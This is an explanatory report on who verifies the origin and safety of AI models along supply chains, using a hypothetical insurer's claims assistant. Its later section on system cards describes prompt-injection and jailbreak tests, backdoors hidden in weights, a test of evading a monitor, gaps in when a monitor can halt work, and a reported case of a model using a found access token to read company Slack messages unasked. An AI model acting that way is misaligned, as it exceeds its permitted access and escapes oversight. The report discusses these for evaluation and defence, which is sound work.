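# Who verifies the origin and safety of the AI models that organisations deploy

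## How a model reaches the organisation that uses it

An AI supply chain is the series of organisations and steps through which a model passes from its first training to the point where somebody relies on its output. Most organisations that use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and writing assistants, did not train it. They buy a product that contains a model, rent access to a model on another company's servers, or download one and adapt it. Somebody then has to decide whether the model is safe to use. How reliable the original maker's name is as a guide to safety depends on what happened to the model along the chain and who checked it.

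Many buyers see little of how a model reaches them. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and GCSCC, a cyber security centre at Oxford University, 78 per cent of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. Only 18 people from 13 organisations took part, so the figure is weak evidence.

EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, received answers from 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of them already use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and EIOPA found that they rely heavily on outside providers. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, a note on the results by the law firm DLA Piper, insurers buy ready-made tools for general needs and build their own applications on third-party or open-source models for core processes.

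A hypothetical insurer falls somewhere between the two. It wants help with claims, which is core business, but has no team to build a system. It therefore buys a claims assistant from a supplier, meaning a company that adapts, hosts or builds on someone else's model and sells the result. The supplier started with a model that anyone can download, trained it further on insurance documents, and runs it on machines rented from a cloud host. A claims handler opens a web page, attaches a file and gets back a summary with a suggested decision. The insurer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use and answers for it to customers and staff, even though nobody who works there has ever handled the model itself.

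### From training to the claims desk

The chain begins with the developer, the organisation that trains the model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and has it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each batch, a program adjusts the model's weights to make its next predictions slightly better. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model behaves, and they make up most of what later parties receive.

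After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. The developer trains it to do both in post-training, which consists of further training on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. Capability gains also increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The results of safety training are stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model learned, so there is no separate safety component for a buyer to check for.

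The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a "defence-in-depth" strategy, in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. Only the safeguards added in training are in the model's weights.

When releasing a model, the developer chooses whether to hand over its weights. With an API model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests to them. With an open-weight model, the developer uploads the weights to a model hub, a public site where others can download them to run and modify. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. The publisher normally adds a licence and a model card, which is its own description of the model, but nothing ensures that the card is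 accurate. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the safety training but not the developer's filters or monitoring, and has to build replacements or go without.

The base model is the model as the developer released it. The insurer's supplier fine-tunes it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, in this case old claims and the decisions that handlers reached. Fine-tuning can change the original weights or produce an adapter, a small file of extra numbers used together with them. Either way, the supplier now has a model that the developer has never tested, and the extra training may have undone some of the safety training. A chain with one fine-tuner is short. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) puts the number of parties contributing to some production models in the dozens.

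The next step is compression, usually by quantisation. Weights often take 16 bits each, so seven billion of them fill about 14 gigabytes of memory, which is expensive. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines a family of formats in which the compression program divides the weights into small blocks, searches for a scale *s* for each block, and stores a whole-number code *q* for each weight. When the model runs, software recovers approximately the original weight, *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. A 4-bit code can take only sixteen values, so quantisation deliberately changes almost every number in the model. On model hubs, someone other than the developer or the eventual user usually does the compression. In the insurer's case, the supplier compresses its own model to save on rent, then gives the host the file and some settings.

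The host loads the file onto its graphics processors (GPUs) and gives the supplier an address for sending requests. The model or its outputs can also change at this stage. Some publishers, including the chip company NVIDIA, attach cryptographic signatures to their models, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking them when a host downloads a model is still a manual job. Outputs can differ from one type of GPU to another even when the weights, prompts and software versions are identical and the model always picks its most likely next word, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on one seven-billion-weight model in which accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the type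 and number of GPUs and how many requests they handled at once.

Last, the supplier builds the application. It writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to the insurer's policy documents, adds filters and a web page, and gives the insurer a login and a contract. Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the components it manages. The developer does not know that an insurer uses its model, and the host knows what hardware it is running but not what counts as a wrong answer about storm damage.

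### What a deployer can inspect

A model's openness determines how much a deployer can check only if the deployer holds the model file. The usual division between open-weight and API models leaves this out.

| | API model | Open-weight model on the deployer's own machines | The insurer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Out of reach | Deployer can compare it with the published file | Out of reach, though the base model is public |
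| Version | Provider can change it behind the same name | Changes only when the deployer changes it | Supplier or host can change it |
| Behaviour | Tests by sending requests | Tests by any method, including study of the model's internal calculations | Tests by sending requests |
| Training data | Whatever the developer discloses | Whatever the developer discloses | Whatever the developer and the supplier disclose |

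The insurer bought a product built on an open-weight model but can see no more of the model than an API customer can. Neumann and Singh point out that a service built around an open model can stay opaque even though the model itself is available to everyone. The insurer could download the base model and test it thoroughly, and still learn rather little about the compressed, fine-tuned version that processes its claims. It may not even know which model to download. Users of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, learned only after its launch that it was built on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

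Plexal and GCSCC list pre-trained models alongside API services among their "grey zones", because an organisation that downloads a model to run in-house inherits its behaviour without fully understanding it or knowing much about the data behind it.

### Three claims inside the word "safe"

When the supplier tells the insurer that the assistant runs on a safe model from a reputable developer, it is making three claims at once. Identity is the claim that this is the model it is said to be. Integrity is the claim that the file is exactly the one its publisher released, with nothing altered since. Behaviour is the claim that the model acts acceptably in this particular use. They come apart easily:

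| What happens in the insurer's chain | Identity | Integrity | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advertised model arrives untouched, but it misreads flood exclusions and recommends refusing valid claims | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| The supplier quietly built on a cheaper base model than the one it names; its file arrives untouched and handles claims well | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| An engineer at the host compresses the file again to save memory; it is still the named model, and it still handles claims well | Holds | Fails | Holds |

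Identity is the hardest of these to define, because nearly every model in use has been modified. It helps to treat identity as a question of whether a description of the model is true. For the insurer's assistant, "This is developer A's model" is false, but "This is developer A's model, which we fine-tuned on claims and compressed to 4 bits" may be true and is far more useful. The evidence for such a description would be the model's provenance, a record of where it came from, what went into it and who changed it.

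Checking a model file's integrity requires a reference file to compare it with. The insurer's chain has two publishers, the developer and the supplier, and the file on the host will not match the one the developer put on the hub, nor is it supposed to. It should be compared with the file the supplier meant to ship, and only the supplier can provide that reference.

Behaviour depends on the whole assembled system, not only on the model. Neumann and Singh give the example of a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a suitable reply. A moment of stress can become a formal report in this way even if no component malfunctions.

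A developer's reputation is therefore evidence only about the model it released, as tested for the uses it had in mind. For that evidence to apply to the model the insurer uses, somebody has to establish which model the supplier started from and account for every change since. Even then, nobody has checked whether the model can interpret a flood exclusion.

### How far ordinary software checks carry over

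*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares the supply chains of software and machine learning models. A software producer writes source code, a build process turns that code and its dependencies (other people's code) into a package, and a consumer downloads the package from a registry. For a model, training replaces the build and a model hub replaces the registry. Both chains have the same eight points of attack, including a compromised dependency, a compromised training process, and a modified model uploaded in place of the real one. Attackers have already exploited some of these. Earlier research focused mostly on poisoned training data, but Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that the attack surface is much wider.

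Software security methods that don't depend on what a package contains transfer well to models. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and it changes if a single bit of the file changes, whether the file holds code or weights. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to such fingerprints, so that a recipient can tell who published the file and that it is unaltered. Meiklejohn and colleagues present signing as a first step that gives a basic notion of integrity. Lists of dependencies transfer less well, partly because few people keep them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

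A signature on ordinary software, like one on a model, does not prove anything about what the program does. But software can be checked in two other ways, and only weak versions of those checks exist for models.

Reviewers can check ordinary software by reading its source code. If they suspect that a program sends customer data abroad, they can search for the instruction that does it. A model made to approve claims that mention a particular garage contains no such instruction. The behaviour is spread across a great many numbers, called weights, that mean nothing on their own. The security company Semgrep, which sells code analysis and so has an interest in the subject, writes in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* that there is currently no reliable way to find a backdoor in weights, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular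 trigger. It adds that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model, though this seems less reassuring given that a backdoor could go undetected.

The other check is to rebuild the program from its published source. If independent parties get the same file, bit for bit, they know that nobody added anything during the build. Volunteers and engineers have made a lot of progress on this. According to figures quoted by Liu and Tsai, over 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, pass continuous rebuild tests.

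The equivalent for a model would be to train it again and compare the weights. They usually will not match, largely because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s together first gives a total of 100.8, which rounds to 101. *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that a GPU splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines them in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Training repeats this a vast number of times, and each step starts from the rounded result of the last. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds two other obstacles, the deliberate randomness in training, such as shuffling the data, and the high cost of a second run. Fixing the random seed makes the shuffling repeatable but does not remove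 the differences in GPU rounding. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), post-training runs with the same base model and seed still produced weights that were not bit-identical.

Some training runs can be repeated exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* cites a research team that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly, and notes that with care training is repeatable on a given platform and software release, though generally not across different hardware. *OPEN-1B* goes further and describes a training run that outsiders can audit step by step on commodity machines with either NVIDIA or Apple processors. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the training system for its V4 model deterministic from end to end. Making the arithmetic repeatable is therefore an engineering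 problem with known, somewhat expensive solutions. An outsider still cannot repeat the training of a typical commercial model, because the developer has not published the data and the exact settings, and the outsider could not afford the computing time.

Compression should be easy to reproduce, because it runs quickly on an ordinary processor and the inputs are often public. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally, and could assess 198. None of the 198 recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression under known conditions. The format has no field for the build environment, and only 19 model cards named the release of the compression program.

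They then tried to rebuild eight files from four of these repositories. They matched one using the model cards alone. After adding two details the cards left out, a compiler setting that governs rounding and the exact number of bits used for each part of the model, they matched seven of the eight on one common type of processor and five on another. Turning off the compiler feature that caused the mismatches barely reduced quality on the one model where they measured it. A few extra lines on a model card would therefore close much of this gap, at least for recent releases, if the publisher also releases the calibration data that guided the compression.

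The insurer could reasonably ask its supplier for those lines and ask that a third party with access to the supplier's full-size weights redo the compression. A match would show that the file on the host came from those weights, but not what the fine-tuning had put into them.

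## What organisations check before they deploy a model

Having a third party redo the compression would cost the insurer money, and somebody in its purchasing department will ask what the exercise is for. The developer of the base model is well known, the supplier has sold the insurer software for years, and two competitors already use the product. It would be easy to stop there. The argument against stopping there has three steps:

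1. Deployers accept a model mainly because of the name of the company behind it.
2. That name is weak evidence about how the model will behave in the deployer's own use.
3. Each party in the chain therefore assumes that another has checked for certain risks, and nobody has.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the party or product is. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, a 2025 interview study by Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, treats trust as a relation between someone who trusts, someone or something they trust, and a particular activity. The insurer might be right to trust its assistant to summarise a letter but wrong to trust it with a policy exclusion, even though the same companies supply it for both tasks. Distrust can also be miscalibrated. An employee of one supplier described a customer that distrusted a language-model service because the customer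 did not understand that a filter could catch the faulty outputs.

### Whose name deployers rely on

Balayn and colleagues interviewed 71 practitioners across 12 private organisations, including suppliers of language-model services and the banks, hardware companies and other firms that use them. They asked about daily work and avoided raising the subject of trust, but interviewees brought it up anyway. In some cases, trust in a company had replaced any judgement about its model. A consultant at a supplier attributed much of its success in getting customers to adopt its AI to their trust in the company. A product manager at a deployer described accepting a supplier's systems because of their long relationship, then had second thoughts: "Maybe it should be a 'trust but verify' situation."

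Five product managers at deployers also felt reassured because another organisation trusted the same service or supplier, or used some language-model service of its own. This is reasonable if the other organisation tested the product. But if each customer adopts a product partly because others have, it may gain many customers with very little testing.

The trusted name in these interviews was mostly the supplier's. The study included no developers of base models, and 48 of the 71 participants worked for two suppliers. Some of the trust came from earlier products. An engineer at one supplier said that customers trusted its "classic AI" and that this trust carried over to its new generative features. The first step of the argument therefore needs amending, and the change makes the problem slightly worse. A supplier's record with conventional software, unlike a developer's record with language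 models, is not evidence about language models.

The same interviews are also evidence against the first step. It would be unfair to call the consumer organisations, meaning those that use the services, complacent. Two-thirds of them, or about six of the nine on the list of participants, voiced distrust of the services. Those in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals worried about privacy and errors in the output, and a consultant at a supplier reported that customers typically wanted to see the technology proven before they brought it in.

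An organisation that distrusts a model may still not check it. Balayn and colleagues distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and found people relying on things they did not trust because their interests conflicted or they had no alternative. A suspicious bank might test a model for months, or it might sign the contract without testing it. Two banks, one insurer and one pharmaceutical company are too few to show which is more common. EIOPA found that European insurers rely heavily on outside providers, but that does not show whether they check the models, since a company can depend on a provider and still test what it buys.

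Engineers who choose open-weight models seem to care even less about whether the developer is well known. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 people who had used models from Hugging Face in software projects on GitHub. Only 12.5 per cent of them rated a known organisation as critical to their choice. Model size came first at 40.3 per cent, followed by documentation at 37.5 and the licence at 34.7.

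Reputation matters more when these users verify the base model they are working with, and 24.2 per cent said they use the organisation's reputation for this. The most common method, at 40 per cent, is checking information on the hub, such as tags and model cards, and 34.7 per cent consult academic publications. Only 14.7 per cent audit the model by hand or inspect its weights, and 11.6 per cent do not verify a model's ancestry at all. Ajibode and colleagues interpret this last group as consciously relying on institutional trust to save time. They may be right, but the percentage alone is not evidence of a motive.

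Much of this evidence comes from the publisher, which fills in the tags and often writes both the model card and the paper. A user who chooses a model for its documentation instead of its publisher's fame therefore still relies largely on the publisher's own claims, and the documentation is often incomplete. Only 22 per cent of the publishers said they provide complete documentation for more than four-fifths of their models, and nearly two-thirds said that time pressure always or often makes documentation harder.

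So the first step holds in a weaker form: users rely heavily on what a model's maker or seller tells them, whether or not the company is famous. Even this is less certain for corporate buyers. Between 5 and 7 per cent of the people Ajibode and colleagues contacted responded, and all the respondents worked with open-source platforms. A company with a procurement department and a compliance team might check more, or check different things.

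### What the name leaves open

Knowing who developed a model does not establish that it is safe for a particular use, even if nobody has altered it since its release, because the developer may have had no reason to test it for that use.

*AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 engineers who build software on pre-trained models, a survey of 86 others, and a classification of 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. One interviewee, who was building speech recognition for children in several rural areas, worked with local organisations to collect recordings of the accents the product would need to recognise. Another rewrote test questions that assumed American culture so that they suited a different one. A third complained that a model's public benchmarks often do not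 match the project's task and field.

A developer could be careful and honest and still not know how its model performs on one of those accents. Users appear to be aware of the general problem. When Ajibode and colleagues asked people who reuse models to pick their three main worries, the most common choice, at 42.1 per cent, was that a model's performance would not match the claims made for it. Security vulnerabilities in the weights or code were at 18.9 per cent.

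The incident data support the same conclusion, with large caveats. Gao and colleagues classed 50.3 per cent of the incidents as failures of reliability or robustness and 30.9 per cent as irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too much on a system's output. About 15 per cent were both. A typical case of irresponsible or unintended use is a company that automates layoffs without human oversight. No test by the model's developer would reveal that an employer planned to do this.

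The database covers many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars that ran red lights, so the percentages do not describe language models specifically. It also contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Gao and colleagues traced just 0.5 per cent of the incidents to the contents of pre-training data, but a member of the public who receives a bad answer can rarely tell what caused it. The incidents had no established link to the interviewees' products, so they cannot show whether more careful checks would have prevented the harm.

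The second step seems sound if it is limited to the deployer's own use. A developer's good reputation is still some evidence that its model lacks faults that matter to nearly every customer, such as readily producing abuse. The developer has a strong reason to look for these faults, and its work benefits everyone who runs the model unchanged.

### Which checks engineers carry out

Of the 18 engineers interviewed by Gao and colleagues, eight relied on companies to follow safe practice and 14 tested the safety of the model themselves, so at least four did both. The interviews do not clearly show that engineers who relied on companies tested less, as would be expected if reliance on a name replaced checking.

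The table gives the number of interviewees who described each practice and the practice's average score in the survey, on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 (a critical task that the respondent prioritises).

| Practice | Interviewees, out of 18 | Survey score, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read up on the model's robustness and ethical risks | 5 | No question |
| Examine what is in the datasets | 3 | No question |
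| Work out who the users are and what is sensitive for them | 3 | No question |
| Rely on companies to follow safe practice | 8 | No question |
| Build a dataset for testing safety | 10 | 3.01 |
| Test the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| Monitor inputs and outputs after release | 7 | No question |
| Collect users' feedback about safety | 9 | 2.86 |

The first three rows are checks that belong at the start, when an engineer is choosing a model for the job. Gao and colleagues conclude that practice is often inadequate at this stage. Most of the effort comes later, after the team has committed to a model and started building. By then, a bad result is more likely to lead to further adjustments than to a different model, although some interviewees did switch.

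The finding that checks are weakest when engineers choose a model rests on less evidence than the size of the study suggests. To keep the questionnaire short, Gao and colleagues asked the 86 survey respondents only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. That excluded all three early checks and reliance on companies. The evidence for the finding is therefore 18 interviews of about an hour each. Somebody who always reads the model card might not have thought to mention it, although the interviewers did ask specifically about choosing a model.

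Ninety-six per cent of the engineers surveyed called it very or extremely important to check the contents of pre-training data, but only three of the interviewees described examining dataset contents of any kind. The gap between what engineers consider important and what they do looks wide, although the survey and interviews covered different groups of people and developers often do not publish the data.

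The effort that goes into "testing" also varies widely. One interviewee picked some questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe. Others used a second language model as a judge, or had software score the outputs and pass the doubtful ones to a human. An insurer that asked its supplier whether it had tested the model would get the same answer in each case.

The engineers gave mundane reasons for doing less than they might. One worked for a small company with little budget, another had no AI safety specialist to turn to, and a third said that no metric exists for deciding when a model is safe enough. In the survey, 83 per cent agreed that a lack of staff made safety work difficult. Written rules did not always help, as one interviewee's company banned untrusted third-party libraries without making clear what counted as untrusted, so its engineers sometimes had to decide for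 themselves. Some organisations do have formal checks, however, and the same interviewee had to document the choice of model and its robustness for a company audit.

### How a check falls between two parties

The third step holds only if people skip checks because they think somebody else is responsible. A product manager at a supplier described this belief to Balayn and colleagues: "There's some inherent trust that it is someone else's problem down the line." The manager added that this is not always true, and that when it isn't, nobody ever deals with the problem.

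The speaker worked for a supplier and was talking about parties further down the chain, so the remark is not an example of a deployer using a developer's reputation as an excuse. Responsibility can move down towards the customer as well as up towards the famous developer, the direction described at the start of this section.

Another employee of a supplier said that some customers try the supplier's services early, when they are more likely to contain faults. The customers' testers should be told about the services' limits first. In theory either the customer or the supplier could do this, but the supplier has no time during the test sessions and trusts the customer to have done it. If the customer expects the supplier to do it, the testers will start without knowing about the limits.

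Something similar may happen with documentation. Seven employees of organisations that use third-party components told Balayn and colleagues that they trusted providers to understand their components' limitations and communicate them clearly. A survey of publishers by Ajibode and colleagues suggests that many components arrive without that information. One engineer told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers in documentation were a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

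These cases show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it leaves a serious risk unexamined. Measuring that would mean following individual models from developer to deployer and recording who tested what. Such a study would be much harder to run than a set of interviews, partly because companies would have to admit what they had not tested.

### What public code can and cannot show

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* examines code that programmers wrote, so it does not depend on what people choose to say, as interviews and surveys do. The researchers started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that security scanners had flagged as unsafe. They searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of these models and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 per cent, in 5,040 projects.

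They then looked at how programmers use the models in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, leaving out test files. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder and converted each file into a graph whose points are pieces of code and whose lines show how data and decisions pass between them. An algorithm searched the graphs for recurring structures around the placeholder. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 195 patterns.

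In the simplest pattern, the code passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. In others, the code first stores the name in a variable or passes it through a function that the programmer wrote. In a fourth group, where a safety check seemed most likely, the code loads the model only if some condition holds. The conditions concern practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the computer already has a copy. The code doesn't check the model's origin or compare its hash with a known value in any of the patterns.

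Inadequate tools are part of the reason that models go unchecked. For ordinary software packages, a programmer can get automatic warnings about known flaws and keep a file of expected hashes. The researchers found no equivalent mechanism that ties a model's name to a verified hash or warns a programmer who loads a flagged model. Hugging Face recommends reviewing a model's code and specifying the exact revision to download, but does not enforce either. Programmers who follow the standard examples will write code that doesn't check the model.

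Organisations may check models in ways that the search for recurring patterns missed. A company might scan each model once, store an approved copy on its own servers and load it with ordinary code. The search could also miss a check that only a few projects perform, each in its own way. The researchers say that the patterns do not mean validation is entirely absent. A flagged file is not necessarily malicious, and the most frequently referenced model on the list is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A model's name in the code also does not prove that anyone runs it.

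This study is also hard to use for estimating how many people check, because it begins with flagged models and looks for the projects that use them. A team that saw the warning and chose another model does not appear in the results, so the method selects for teams that did not see the warning, ignored it, or had a good reason to disregard it. Careful users may have avoided the 78 per cent of flagged models that the search did not find in any project, or perhaps nobody wanted those models anyway.

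Public code is also weak evidence of what companies do in private. Downloads from a hub give no information about organisations that use a model through OpenAI's API, because they never handle a model file.

### When relying on a name is reasonable

No organisation can check everything. An insurer with no machine-learning staff cannot repeat a developer's safety tests, and it would be wasteful for thousands of deployers to run the same tests on the same model. It is often rational to rely on a competent expert instead.

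Balayn and colleagues accept much of this. The chains they studied involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, and they think it very unlikely that anyone could form a well-informed view of everyone involved. They suggest that organisations develop informed trust in the parties close to them and "blind" but calibrated trust in the distant ones. The insurer would examine its supplier properly, and trust that the supplier had good reasons for trusting whoever collected the training data.

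It is sensible for organisations to rely on checks made by their suppliers, but the longer the chain of suppliers, the less confident they should be that every check was done. If each of five parties has an independent 90 per cent chance of having done the checks that the next one assumes, the chance that all five did them is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The numbers are invented, and independence is doubtful, since a careful supplier will probably choose a careful host. Still, an insurer that considers only its own supplier's 90 per cent will be too confident about the whole chain.

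On a simple expected-cost view, the insurer should run a check when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the assistant has a fault the check would catch, *L* is the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* is the cost of the check. If testing the assistant on a few hundred old flood claims costs £5,000 and a systematic error would cost £500,000, the test is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. The developer's good reputation can make *p* very small for faults the developer looked for, but it hardly changes *p* for misread flood exclusions, which the developer never looked for.

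The first condition for relying on a company is that it examined the relevant question on a version of the model close enough to the one in use. Updates make this condition harder to meet. A researcher told Balayn and colleagues that some product managers and customers did not realise how often the components changed, so they did not revise their trust after a change.

The company also needs a reason to report its findings honestly. Commercial pressure can work for or against this. Two participants thought that the need to win customers' trust, along with constraints such as trade secrets, could lead companies to give misleading signals. An engineer at a supplier thought companies have to be careful because they lose everything if their product offends people and customers leave.

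That pressure only helps if people discover failures and can trace them to the company responsible. An abusive chatbot is embarrassing within hours, but a claims assistant that wrongly recommends refusing one flood claim in thirty leads to letters that look like any other refusal, and most of the recipients will never know that a model was involved. The supplier could keep an excellent reputation for years while this went on, and the developer might never hear about it.

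Finally, somebody must have accepted the job of handling problems with the model. One software developer told Balayn and colleagues that knowing who had this job made an AI system easier to trust. Balayn and colleagues suggest that when nobody can test a model comprehensively in advance, the company that produces it take on the duty to keep testing and correcting it after deployment. The customer then has to trust the company to do a specified job, which is easier to monitor than the model's general quality.

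The insurer can probably rely on the developer for the model's general behaviour, as long as it has some evidence that the supplier's changes left that behaviour intact. It can't rely on others for flood exclusions unless the supplier has tested how the model handles them. A supplier that has done so should be able to say how many claims it tested and what the error rate was. If it can't, the insurer can test the model itself, using old claims and staff who know how those claims should have been decided.

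## What the developer tests and what its results cover

Most of the evidence about a model's general behaviour comes from the company that trained it. When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on its tests, their results and the model's safeguards. The equivalent for an open-weight model is a model card, though some model cards on model hubs are only a few lines long. In both cases the developer chooses the tests and decides how much to publish.

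Suppose a second supplier offers the insurer a claims assistant built on GPT-6 Astra, an API model that OpenAI released in September 2026. When the insurer asks whether the model is safe, the supplier sends OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This is close to the best case for relying on a developer, because the card is detailed and includes several results unfavourable to OpenAI.

### Inside the GPT-6 Astra card

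OpenAI ran most of the tests itself. Outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ran some with the access OpenAI gave them.

| Area | Test | Version and safeguards | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Difficult conversations based on real use, plus harmless requests that the model might wrongly decline | Model without the filters around it; tests for under-18s kept their protections on | OpenAI |
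| Jailbreaks | Prompts designed to get round the model's refusals | Model without production safeguards | OpenAI |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material that the model reads | Safeguards on in Gray Swan's test | OpenAI, Gray Swan |
| Health and factual errors | Medical questions, and conversations in which users had reported errors | Not stated | OpenAI |
| Alignment | Simulated work in which the model could deceive people or exceed its permissions | Varies; many tests leave out the surrounding safeguards | OpenAI, UK AISI, Apollo Research |
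| Monitorability | Whether a second model can spot misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning and actions | Astra with and without instructions to evade the monitor | OpenAI, UK AISI |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tasks in biology, cyberattack and AI research | Some tests use a "helpful-only" version that does not decline dangerous requests | OpenAI, SecureBio, Irregular |
| Safeguards | Attempts to break through the model's protections | Model together with its safeguards | OpenAI, SecureBio, four private firms |

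Astra withstood 98.2 per cent of jailbreak attempts that sought help with the most severe biological harms, against 10.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise attackers from its training.

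Prompt injection matters more to an insurer, because a claimant could hide an instruction to approve the claim in a repair invoice. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injection attacks. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once 8.5 per cent of the time. Part of the difference arises because Gray Swan's figure covers 15 attempts rather than one. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.21 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3 per cent. The rest is presumably because Gray Swan used different and harder attacks.

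To test alignment, roughly whether the model does what people intend and stays within its authority, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in place of the original model. A monitoring program flagged 34 serious violations by Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages without asking permission.

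OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities against its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of concern, High and Critical. It classed Astra as High in biology and chemistry, below High in AI self-improvement, and Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In one experiment, Astra worked for 29 hours without expert guidance and broke into a web browser through previously unknown flaws. The browser turned out to lack some of its usual protections, so OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

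### Which version produced the score

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the safeguards were on. A developer has to remove them to find out how much harm a model could do, and leave them in place to find out what a customer could get from the finished product.

Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63 per cent, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. But it declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI relies on the higher figure, which is sensible when the worry is that the model knows too much. An insurer that wants to know how often staff would get a useful answer would have to count refusals as failures.

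*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results from both before and after they add safeguards. The researchers tried this on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had no access to the versions without safeguards, so they substituted chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters.

The distinction has become more important as models have improved. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the leading American developers used to say that their models lacked dangerous capabilities in biology. They now say that their best models might have them, and that filters and the security around the weights prevent misuse. Customers can no longer assume that these models would be harmless without the filters.

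Anthropic sells a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable is for general use and has extra protections that stop it performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An organisation that says it uses "Anthropic's latest model" could be using either version.

The safeguards can depend on how the supplier connects to the model, even under a single product name. OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that Astra is acting outside its instructions and can pause a conversation. It does not apply this monitor to requests sent through its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In its newer Responses interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the work when requests are sent in some ways. The supplier's engineers choose how to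 connect, probably for convenience, and the claims handler sees the same web page whichever they choose.

### Other developers' cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers much of the same ground, reporting on safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty, safety when the model acts on its own, and alignment. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. It reports that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying properties. That seems a fair way to save effort, but a deployer who wants to check the reasoning also needs the earlier assessment.

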